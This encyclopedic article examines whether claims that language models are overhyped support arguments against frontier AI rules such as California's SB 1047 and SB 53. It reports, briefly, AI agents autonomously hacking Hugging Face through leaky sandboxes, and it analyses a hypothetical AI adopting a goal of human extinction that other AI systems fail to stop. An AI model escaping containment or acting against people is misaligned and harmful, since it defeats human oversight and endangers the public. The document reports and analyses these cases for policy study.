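# Claims that language models are overhyped as arguments against frontier AI regulation

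## Language models, frontier AI rules and the three policy disputes

Frontier AI regulation sets rules for developers of the most capable AI models to prevent severe, large-scale harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack. The European Union, California and New York have all enacted such rules since 2024, and members of the US Congress have proposed several more. Opponents object on many grounds, including cost, competition and which level of government should act. Some argue that large language models cannot really reason, or will never lead to human-level intelligence, so laws against catastrophe address an imaginary danger. This argument has come up in disputes over California's Senate Bill 1047, the EU's AI Act and federal attempts to block state AI laws.

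### What a language model is, and what changed after 2023

A large language model is an AI system that developers train mainly to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions, solve problems or act as an agent. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over trillions of tokens. To generate text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it and runs the model again.

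A system trained only in this way continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question, so developers also train it on example answers and human ratings. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had this additional training. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the EU's political deal of December 2023, still described the mechanism as predicting successive words from internet data, but added that the models already competed with people on many academic and professional tests.

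That description is now out of date. From 2024 developers put much more effort into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, a program checks whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI released the first widely used model of this type, o1, in September 2024. Developers also began to train models as agents, which run in a loop with tools. The model's output goes to a tool such as a web browser or a command line, the result comes back as new text, and the model picks the next step, sometimes for hours.

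Such a model still produces one token at a time, but its later training rewards solving a problem or finishing a task rather than matching something a person once wrote. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a fair description of the model's output, but it leaves out this later training. Whether the result should be called "reasoning" is a separate and contested question. California's legislature voted on SB 1047 about two weeks before o1 came out, so most of what people said about language models in that dispute concerned an older type of system.

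### Frontier models, compute thresholds and AGI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use proxies such as the amount of computation used in training, the cost of training, or the size of the developer. Under California's current law, SB 53, a frontier model is a "foundation model" trained using more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks.

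That number is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training a standard model takes six operations for each weight, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26.

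This measure appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate the total before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what the model understands. But computation only roughly tracks ability. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* pointed out that smaller models with more and better data were already beating larger ones, so a fixed threshold loses its meaning over time. The total also depends on which training counts. SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), while SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, so the training that produces reasoning models and agents can push a model over the threshold.

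Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Some people require only that a system do most paid work as well as people do, while others require it to learn new skills as a person does, so people who agree about what today's models can do may still disagree about how close AGI is. Neither SB 1047's definition of a covered model nor SB 53's definition of a frontier model mentions AGI.

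### Rules on models and rules on uses

Use-based regulation governs particular applications or misuses of AI, not the development of the underlying model. While SB 1047 awaited the governor's decision, Kohler (2024) wrote in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that other state laws tried to curb harmful outputs such as misinformation and discrimination, whereas SB 1047 focused mainly on how developers build a model.

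The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), for example, would have imposed a duty to test. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", the bill's term for the severe harms it aimed to prevent. The developer would also have had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable.

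The AI Fraud Accountability Act, a federal bill against deepfake fraud listed in the law firm Steptoe's legislative tracker (2026), would prohibit digitally impersonating someone with intent to defraud. It would apply to the person who commits the fraud, after the act, whether they used a cheap voice-cloning program or the most expensive model. The testing duty instead applies to a handful of large developers before there is any victim, whatever their customers intend.

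Doubts about language models therefore weaken the case for one rule much more than the other. If no model can help anyone build a weapon, the tests for that danger will find nothing, and an opponent can call them a waste. But fraud with cloned voices already happens, regardless of which theory of machine intelligence is right. A legislature can pass both kinds of rule. In his message on SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom said he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI in the preceding 30 days (Newsom 2024).

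### The three disputes

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models above thresholds for both computation and cost. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish it in redacted form. Developers would then have needed yearly outside audits and had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) stressed that developers would have filled in the details of their protocols themselves. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it measured support after amendments. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it sorted models by size and ignored whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, but he also expressly disagreed with "those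 who say there's no problem here to solve".

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a lighter law. SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents. It omits SB 1047's requirements for audits and a shutdown capability. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) quoted the governor's office calling it the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation. New York Governor Kathy Hochul then signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explained that the amendments would replace the act's compute-cost test for developers with a $500 million revenue test. The final version is closer to California's law, though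 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that other provisions differ markedly. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, described signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks of this sort.

The EU's AI Act began as a law about uses of AI. The European Commission's 2021 proposal banned some applications, put strict duties on high-risk ones (which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 percent of the total) and required transparency for certain others. A company that supplied a model for others to build on had few duties beyond cooperating with them. Then OpenAI launched ChatGPT, days before the member states settled their negotiating position, and whether to regulate model developers directly became one of the most heavily lobbied questions in the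 talks. The deal reached in December 2023 regulated them in two tiers, which the final law kept. Every provider of a "general-purpose AI model" must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, must also evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but the provider can argue otherwise.

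The American dispute over preemption, meaning a federal measure that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject, has changed several times since 2025. It began with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation inside a budget bill. The moratorium passed the House, The Markup (2025) reported, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. It would have covered much more than frontier rules. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell defended state action on robocalls and deepfakes. President Donald Trump then issued an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states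 with "onerous" ones. The next proposal in Congress, the draft Great American AI Act, was narrower. It would have suspended state laws for three years, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its clause focused on laws that specifically regulate model development, so it was aimed at frontier rules more than deepfake bans.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traced a shift in the politics to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented cyber capabilities. Bullock wrote that the White House had spent the preceding months dismissing national security worries about AI. By early December 2026, three serious frontier AI bills were under discussion in Congress, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) observed that none of them would override stronger state laws. One is a revision of the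 FRONTIER Act, whose original version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) described the revision as "floor preemption", which overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in place.

### Timeline

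- **December 8, 2023:** EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act, including separate rules for general-purpose models.
- **August 1, 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **August 28–29, 2024:** California's Assembly and Senate pass SB 1047.
- **September 29, 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **July 1, 2025:** The US Senate removes the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill.
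- **August 2, 2025:** The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on January 1, 2026.
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- **December 19, 2025:** Hochul signs the RAISE Act, with amendments agreed.
- **March 20, 2026:** The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
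- **March 27, 2026:** Hochul signs the final version of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- **June 4, 2026:** Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on the draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.
- **July 23, 2026:** Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors.
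- **November 19, 2026:** Trahan publishes an outline of the revised FRONTIER Act, which would let stronger state laws stand.

### What "overhyped" can mean

People who call language models overhyped may be making quite different claims. Some mean that the models match patterns in their training data and do not reason. Some predict that no amount of extra computation or training will turn this kind of system into AGI. Others make a narrower claim about a particular danger, for instance that a model gives a would-be poisoner no information that a search engine would not. Often the complaint is that company valuations and sales pitches are far out of proportion to what the products can do, and that talk of danger is itself part of the pitch.

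A person can hold one of these views and reject the rest. A researcher may think that language models will never amount to AGI and still expect them to write working attack code. An investor may think AI shares are far overpriced and have no opinion about biological risks. The claim about particular dangers most directly contradicts the premise of a law like SB 1047. The bill partly allowed for that claim by excluding from its definition of critical harm any harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A critic who argues from "these models do not reason" or "this is not the road to AGI" to "this law is unnecessary" needs a further premise about what such models cannot be used to do.

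## How doubts about language models become an argument against regulation

The four claims about language models are that they do not really reason, that they are not a path to AGI, that reports of particular dangers are exaggerated, and that their economic value is oversold. Any one of these could be true while the other three were false.

Suppose language models only recombine patterns from their training data and never reason in a sense that would satisfy a critic. A cheap chess computer beats almost everyone without understanding the game as a person does. A pattern-matching system that handles a much wider range of tasks could likewise write code for cyberattacks and make a great deal of money. If AGI only means doing most paid work as well as people do, it might qualify as AGI.

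Or suppose the models do reason, but only about things that people write down. Such a system might prove theorems, break into computer networks and earn its developer a fortune, yet be unable to learn a simple household chore. It would not be AGI under any definition that requires learning new skills as a person does. Yann LeCun, the best-known scientific critic of language models, often uses examples of this kind. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told a US Senate committee that a child readily learns to fill a dishwasher while domestic robots still cannot (LeCun 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*).

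A report about one danger can be wrong even if the model is very capable. Andrew Ng, the founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made this point about biological weapons in late 2023, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He wrote that ChatGPT gives sensible advice on winning an Olympic medal, but winning one remains very hard. Similarly, someone with advice on making a pathogen would still have to do difficult lab work. This argument could hold even for a model that reasons well, sells well and is close to AGI.

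Poor financial returns are also weak evidence of what models can do. Briefly's *Andrew Ng says AGI is decades away* cited a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 56 percent of 4,454 chief executives reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI over the previous year, and only 12 percent reported both. Slow adoption could produce figures like these no matter how good the models were. Ravi Kumar, who runs the IT services company Cognizant, told Fortune (2026) that most businesses had not yet done the hard work. The survey also doesn't measure misuse, such as a hostile government using a model to write attack code.

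LeCun accepts the four claims to different degrees. In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble that today's models are useful and have a market but will certainly not lead to human-level intelligence. Brown University (2026) reported a talk in which he called the industry's bet on human-level language models "complete BS", so his complaint about money is more about what investors expect than what the products do. In a speech at the United Nations that year, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he said the models are smart only in coding and mathematics, and that people greatly overstate the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes.

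### The argument in full

LeCun made the case most fully in an October 2023 interview with the Financial Times, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He said current models do not understand how the world works and cannot plan or really reason. A 17-year-old, he argued, learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, which no self-driving car could train itself to do. He therefore compared regulating the most advanced models to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them. Debate about the risk of human extinction was, in his view, "very premature" until somebody had a design that could rival a cat's ability to learn. He said regulating research and development would be "incredibly counterproductive".

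Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, summarizing a later interview with the Wall Street Journal, listed what LeCun thinks cats have and language models lack: a mental model of how physical things behave, lasting memory, the ability to plan and some reasoning ability. Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduced a post in which he warned against mistaking a superhuman ability to store and retrieve knowledge for intelligence. On this view, passing a bar exam mainly shows that a model has stored a lot of legal knowledge.

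As a set of premises, the argument against frontier regulation runs like this:

1. Language models lack general reasoning and will not gain it.
2. The severe harms that frontier rules target require general reasoning.
3. Rules against harms that cannot occur bring only costs.

The conclusion is that there should be no such rules. LeCun did not lay out the argument this way in the interview, but the form is useful because the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false.

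The best support for premise 1, that the models lack general reasoning and will not gain it, is a claim about their design. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation between LeCun and a senior Google executive, discusses three limits. One concerns what a system can predict. A model can predict text by giving a probability to every token in a finite vocabulary. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, and much of the detail is unpredictable anyway. A system that learns from the physical world therefore has to make its predictions in terms of a more abstract description, much as the gas law PV = nRT ignores the position of every molecule.

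Planning is a further problem. LeCun thinks it requires a "world model", which takes the state of the world s at time t and a possible action a, and predicts the next state:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

With such a function, a system can test sequences of actions internally to find one that reaches its goal, even in an unfamiliar situation. A pure language model writes one token after another without this search. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, which LeCun considers a very primitive form of search.

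The remaining limit LeCun describes is that training can't cover every possible question. Developers fill gaps by training a model on experts' answers, but a model that seemed brilliant can still fail on an unfamiliar version of a simple question. If LeCun is right, more computation and more examples will make more questions familiar to the model but won't fix the underlying flaw.

For premise 2, that severe harms require general reasoning, the case rests on how many separate things have to go wrong in a catastrophe. Ng proposed listing the steps, estimating the probability of each and multiplying. His worked example covers human extinction over the next 100 years. A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (below 0.1 percent), other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it (below 1 percent), and it gains the means to kill everyone (below 1 percent). The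 product is

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million. A defender of premise 2 can combine this with LeCun's point about coverage. Someone building a weapon runs into failed experiments and faulty equipment that no document describes, and a system that copes only with familiar problems would be least helpful there.

Ng also expected the way the technology spreads to offer some protection. He predicted that pharmaceutical companies would be producing cheap new cures before a poorly funded terrorist could design a pathogen, which would give governments a warning. In cybersecurity, he thought defenders gain most when AI exposes flaws, because they can patch them. But he saw a realistic risk when one side has better tools, such as when a state attacks a regional bank.

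Premise 3 is that preventing impossible harms is pure waste, and LeCun and Ng both think the waste would be large. The Nation (2024) quoted LeCun's warning that without open-source AI, start-ups "will just die" and academic research on large models will end. Ng argued that licensing and reporting duties protect large companies from new competitors, that talk of extinction puts students off the field, and that it takes up limited attention in Congress and the White House that could go to AI products that are actually risky. The comparison with 1925 also points to a practical difficulty, because engineers made jets safe by working on jets, and a developer cannot do much safety testing on a machine that nobody knows how to design.

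This case is coherent and requires no bad faith, but its arithmetic is weak. Ng offered the numbers as an illustration and called some of his assumptions debatable, yet the result depends almost entirely on them. If each step had a 10 percent probability, the result would be one in a thousand. Multiplying also works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. A system able to gain control of nuclear weapons would presumably also be good at hiding from other AI systems, so the later probabilities should probably be higher than they look in isolation. The estimate also covers only an AI acting on its own, and leaves out attacks by people using a model, which laws like SB 1047 were also meant to prevent.

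LeCun and Ng both stopped short of the argument's full conclusion. A month before the *Financial Times* interview, LeCun told the Senate committee only that language models have "limited abilities to reason". Speaking for Meta, he welcomed working with regulators on transparency requirements, safety mitigations and standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Some of that is close to what SB 53 later required. Ng asked Congress to fund agencies to estimate catastrophic risks and to mandate transparency for companies that reach large audiences. Both opposed burdening the development of the technology itself. Press accounts tended to omit this distinction. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us* summed up LeCun's view as AI being too dumb to regulate, and objected that he had ignored biased image generators and disinformation. The numbered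 argument doesn't apply to such harms, because they do not require general reasoning.

### Weaker versions

Many opponents of frontier AI regulation would not defend all three premises. They can instead argue that it is too early to regulate, that governments should regulate uses rather than models, or that fear of AI benefits the leading companies.

LeCun's comparison with jets supports the weaker claim that it is too early to regulate. This claim needs premise 1 only in the present tense: language models do not have general reasoning yet. It still needs premise 2, because if a model without general reasoning could help cause a disaster, the time for rules might already have come. Premise 3 is replaced by the claim that rules written now would fit the eventual danger badly and that lawmakers will have time to write better ones. LeCun has given a reason to expect that time. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는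 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he told a meeting in Seoul in October 2026 that AI develops gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and dominate humanity. This version is easier to defend than "never", but someone who said "not yet" in 2023 has to reassess that judgment against the models of 2026.

The case for regulating uses is older than the dispute about language models. The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021) quoted LeCun in favor of regulating particular applications more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Ng has developed the idea furthest. He told the Senate forum that an electric motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car is an application. He argued that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power machinery in a bioweapons lab, so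 it makes sense to regulate weapons and medical devices rather than motors. He considers training computation as poor a guide to danger as horsepower. He would base the rules on an application's type and reach, so a chatbot with 100 million users would face stricter rules than a research project with 100 users.

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to his readers about SB 1047, Ng applied this to liability. He argued that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use of a motor, they would either shut down or make motors too small to be useful. The world would have fewer guided bombs, but also no blenders or dialysis machines. His argument relies on language models being open to misuse, and the letter never claims that they reason badly. Ng wrote that nobody knows how to build a model that people cannot adapt to harmful ends, that users can strip the safety training out of open models,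 and that attackers can trick closed ones into giving harmful answers.

The use-based version therefore needs neither premise 1 nor premise 2. It replaces premise 3 with the claim that rules on models are very burdensome and add little protection beyond rules on uses. This makes it the hardest version to refute by pointing to a more capable model. But it fits poorly with the full argument, in which catastrophic misuse cannot happen. The motor analogy is also open to challenge. A bomb maker has many motors to choose from, and a bigger one rarely makes the difference, but the choice of model does matter if the largest models can do dangerous things that smaller ones cannot.

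The third complaint is about who benefits. In 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others, of lobbying for rules that would favor their own companies, and The Decoder reported his view that warnings from scientists such as Hinton and Bengio gave the lobbyists ammunition. In his statement to the Senate forum, Ng described a wider set of incentives: large companies want to avoid competing with open-source software, non-profits raise funds to fight the dangers they describe, and individuals gain attention and speaking fees. He acknowledged that some who promote these fears are sincere. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reported that Ng regards the latest warnings as a publicity wave meant to shape regulation.

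Sukhareva's *In Support of Yann LeCun* blames exaggerated promises and warnings from Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for frightening the EU into passing the AI Act. That could explain some of the rules for general-purpose models, but the Commission proposed the Act itself in 2021, before the chatbot boom.

The argument that regulation favors incumbents needs only part of premise 3: that the rules have real costs, which fall mainly on smaller competitors. It does not need premises 1 and 2, but without them it proves less than people often suppose. A company may profit from a rule against a real danger, as makers of smoke alarms do. An opponent who argues that a law should not exist because it helps OpenAI has to show either that the danger is imaginary, which requires premises 1 and 2, or that the harm to competition outweighs the protection. That harm depends on the details of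 the law. SB 53's revenue threshold, for example, spares most start-ups the duty to publish a safety framework.

### Human-level AI by another route

LeCun has said for years that machines will eventually match people. In the 2023 interview he said there was no question that machines smarter than people would one day assist us, and in *Learning Abstractions* he again had "no question" that they would equal humans in every domain. He objects to language models as the way to get there. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes how he left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs, which builds world models instead of larger chatbots.

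Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that world-model systems might need about a decade to mature, and at the United Nations he ruled out human-level intelligence in the next two or three years. But a decade is not long for a legislature. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put human-level AGI five to ten years away. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because a mature world model may not amount to human-level AI, but the two men seem to disagree more about how to reach human-level AI than about when it will arrive.

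This limits what premise 1 can support. The premise concerns only language models, whereas SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training computation and generality, so a large enough world model could also qualify. Someone who shares LeCun's expectations can argue that today's rules cover the wrong systems or have come too soon, but not that dangerous systems will never exist.

LeCun makes a separate argument about control for that later period. He told the *Financial Times* that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that developers could build "moral character" into advanced systems, much as societies use laws to govern people. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports similar reasoning from him about recent incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.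 LeCun said that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, that the sandboxes (the isolated environments meant to contain them) were leaky and badly designed, and that such incidents were "totally preventable".

He may well be right about the sandboxes. But this defense assumes that language-model agents can carry out a real cyberattack, and major cyberattacks are among the harms that SB 1047 aimed to prevent. An opponent of regulation can still argue that companies will fix their containment without a law. That claim is about how well companies manage their own risks, and it would need support even if the doubts about language models' reasoning are correct.

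## The campaign against California's SB 1047

Few opponents of SB 1047 made a full argument that the limits of language models made the bill useless. Opponents did express doubts about the models in letters and interviews, but mostly in a sentence or a footnote alongside longer arguments about liability, open models and start-ups. Newsom did not rely on these doubts in his veto message.

### Where the doubts appeared

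On August 27, 2024, the day before the Assembly voted, eight organizations asked Newsom to veto the bill. They included the internet trade association NetChoice (2024), the free-market think tank R Street Institute, and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress. They called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. They added that, according to the latest academic research, language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, meaning they pose no existential threat".

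The footnote for this quotation in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) links to a ScienceDaily press summary rather than the research itself. The study it summarizes argued that most emergent abilities (those that seem absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones) come from in-context learning, in which a model performs a task using examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

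Even if the summary was accurate, it did little to support a veto, because a person could use a model in a mass-casualty attack whether or not the model could teach itself anything or threaten humanity. The groups were right that no such attack had happened, but the bill was meant to prevent the first one. They covered both points in one short paragraph and did not rely heavily on either. They said the bill's "fundamental problem" was that it regulated model development instead of misuse, which is the use-based objection.

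Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, represents a district in Silicon Valley and signed three letters against the bill that August. In her August 7 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and that there was so far little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She accepted that dangerous capabilities might one day justify restrictions on open models, but cited a federal report that advised against restricting them for now.

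Doubts about language models themselves entered the campaign on August 19, when Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another Silicon Valley Democrat in Congress, wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the California Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). In a footnote to a sentence about the science committee's 15 hearings on AI risks, they directed Rivas to the October 2023 testimony of Emily Bender, a linguist who regards language models as imitators of text and wants Congress to act on present harms. They wrote that her testimony "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047", but did not name the assumptions.

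In another footnote, Lofgren and Eshoo cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper that argued that apparent jumps in ability often come from the way researchers score the tests. They wrote that this analysis had "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities and "sparks of artificial general intelligence". The footnote supports a more modest statement in the main text, that AI safety researchers disagree about the scope and definitions of their field. From this they concluded that the evidence for such a restrictive law was lacking "at this time".

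These opponents of the bill used research on language models to argue that the science was unsettled, without claiming that the danger was impossible. They wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, a position that did not depend on the models being weak. They also argued that a developer in another state could release an open model that Californians would download.

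LeCun criticized the bill's supporters in September, when the bill was on Newsom's desk. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies had urged Newsom to sign it, and Hinton had endorsed their letter. The next day, VentureBeat reported LeCun's reply that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed their inexperience, their "naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be" and their wild overestimates of their employers' lead.

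This is the "not yet" version of the argument, a forecast that could be tested. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 that same month. LeCun had less information than some of the people he was criticizing, who worked at the companies building the next models, though they may have been too impressed by their own work. Neither side had to disclose any test results, and SB 1047 would have changed that, among other things.

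Mark Lemley, a law professor, gave the most weight to doubts about language models' abilities. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, when the interviewer asked whether the bill had merit, he said people had significantly overstated the risk of rogue AI. He thought they were mostly "confusing generative AI’s ability to SOUND intelligent with real intelligence". He accepted that autonomous weapons pose real risks, but thought it overkill to apply the bill's safeguards to an AI designed to write poetry.

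The poetry example does not apply well to SB 1047, whose thresholds would have excluded a small poetry program. A model large enough to exceed them could also write computer code. Lemley discussed only AI that escapes control, but the bill also covered people misusing a model. He ended more cautiously than he began, saying he was "just not sure" that the benefits were worth the costs to start-ups and open-source developers.

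Some researchers expressed a related doubt about measurement. In a statement quoted by CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, academics from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and ‘capability’ assessment". Their objection is more a reason to doubt the bill's tests than to believe the models are harmless, since nobody can confidently rule out a dangerous ability that can't be reliably measured.

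### What opponents mostly argued

Many opponents objected to the bill's liability rules. Fortune (2024) reported that Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told a conference that none of lawmakers' roughly 700 recent AI proposals was worse than SB 1047, because it made developers liable. CalChamber (2024) and its allies agreed that efforts to promote AI safety were "critical", but asked for a veto, objecting to "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". According to Roll Call (2024), the eight members of Congress who wrote to Newsom on August 15, including Lofgren and Eshoo, thought it unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what users do with their products.

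Arguments against holding developers liable for misuse tend to assume that the models are useful to criminals. Chamber of Progress' campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* repeated an example from the policy analyst Dean Ball, in which a skilled hacker with poor English uses ChatGPT to write an email that tricks staff at a wastewater plant into giving up their passwords. Ball argued that the developer cannot know the purpose of such a harmless-looking message, so prosecuting the developer would be like prosecuting Ford because a bank robber used a Mustang. The hacker writes all of the malicious code himself, so the model's contribution is small. The comparison with a car would be much weaker if the model wrote the code as well.

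In a 14-page letter to Wiener on August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) relied on the expectation of rapid progress. The firm cited an estimate that the computation used to train AI models was growing 4.1 times a year, and argued that the bill's thresholds would soon cover many start-ups. At that rate, a developer using a quarter of a threshold's computation today would reach the threshold in about a year, and one using a seventeenth would reach it in two years. The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations. But the bill applied that number only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, so the count did not show that these models would fall under the bill.

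Andreessen Horowitz called SB 1047's benefits to California "essentially nil" because federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. This reasoning did not depend on the models being harmless. The firm also argued that the bill's terms were vague, that large companies could afford the lawyers while start-ups could not, and that the Constitution does not let one state burden commerce across the country in this way.

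Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was probably the most influential academic opponent. Li (2024) opened *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* by observing that AI was "more advanced than ever". She feared that developers would be punished for misuse they could not predict, that programmers would not build on a model that someone else could switch off, and that universities would lose access to open models. She also called the thresholds arbitrary and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. None of these objections depends on whether language models reason. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed Li's AI start-up, which Li's article did not mention.

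OpenAI even conceded in its main objection that there were serious risks. Lovely cited a report that the company had told Wiener the risks were matters of national security, which the federal government should regulate instead of the states. Lofgren and Eshoo also wanted Congress to take the lead, partly because the United States would have to negotiate international rules on AI.

Wiener changed the bill on several of these points, but not enough to win over its opponents. According to GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, the mid-August amendments removed the threat of perjury charges, dropped a planned new agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Developers who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model would not be liable. Li and Andreessen Horowitz had criticized an earlier, harsher version than the one that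 reached Newsom. Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed the amendments but still thought the bill would push developers toward closed models and help large companies entrench themselves.

The objections that spread from one opponent to another were mostly these practical ones. Lovely recounts in *Lies and deception* how Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, cited both Li and the members of Congress when she came out against the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members in its own letter.

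In September, *Open Letter* (Stoica, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), which had 228 signatories including LeCun, asked for a veto on the grounds that the bill would stifle open-source development, investment and small businesses. Many signatories added personal messages. One called AI "overblown marketing" and did not expect real artificial intelligence in the next 100 years, and another predicted that "AI panic will look silly by 2028". Such messages were again rare, though, and one founder wrote that his company relied on open-source AI for "reasoning tasks".

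The following table sorts the main documents by their arguments.

| Document | Main grounds | Role of doubts about the models |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 | Start-ups, liability, vagueness, open models, limits on state power | None |
| Li, August 6 | Liability, open models, academic research, neglect of bias and deepfakes | None |
| Lofgren's letter to Wiener, August 7 | Immature safety science, neglect of present harms, open models, liability | Supporting: little evidence of mass-casualty harm |
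| Statement by university researchers, early August | Open models, research, the state's economy | Supporting: forecasts and capability tests called unscientific |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, August 19 | Immature safety science, open models, competition, federal role | Supporting: two footnotes |
| NetChoice and others, August 27 | Regulating misuse instead of development, compliance costs, vagueness | Supporting: one paragraph |
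| Lemley's interview, September | Overstated risk of rogue AI, start-ups, open models | Central |
| LeCun's post, September | Supporters overestimate near-term AI | Central |
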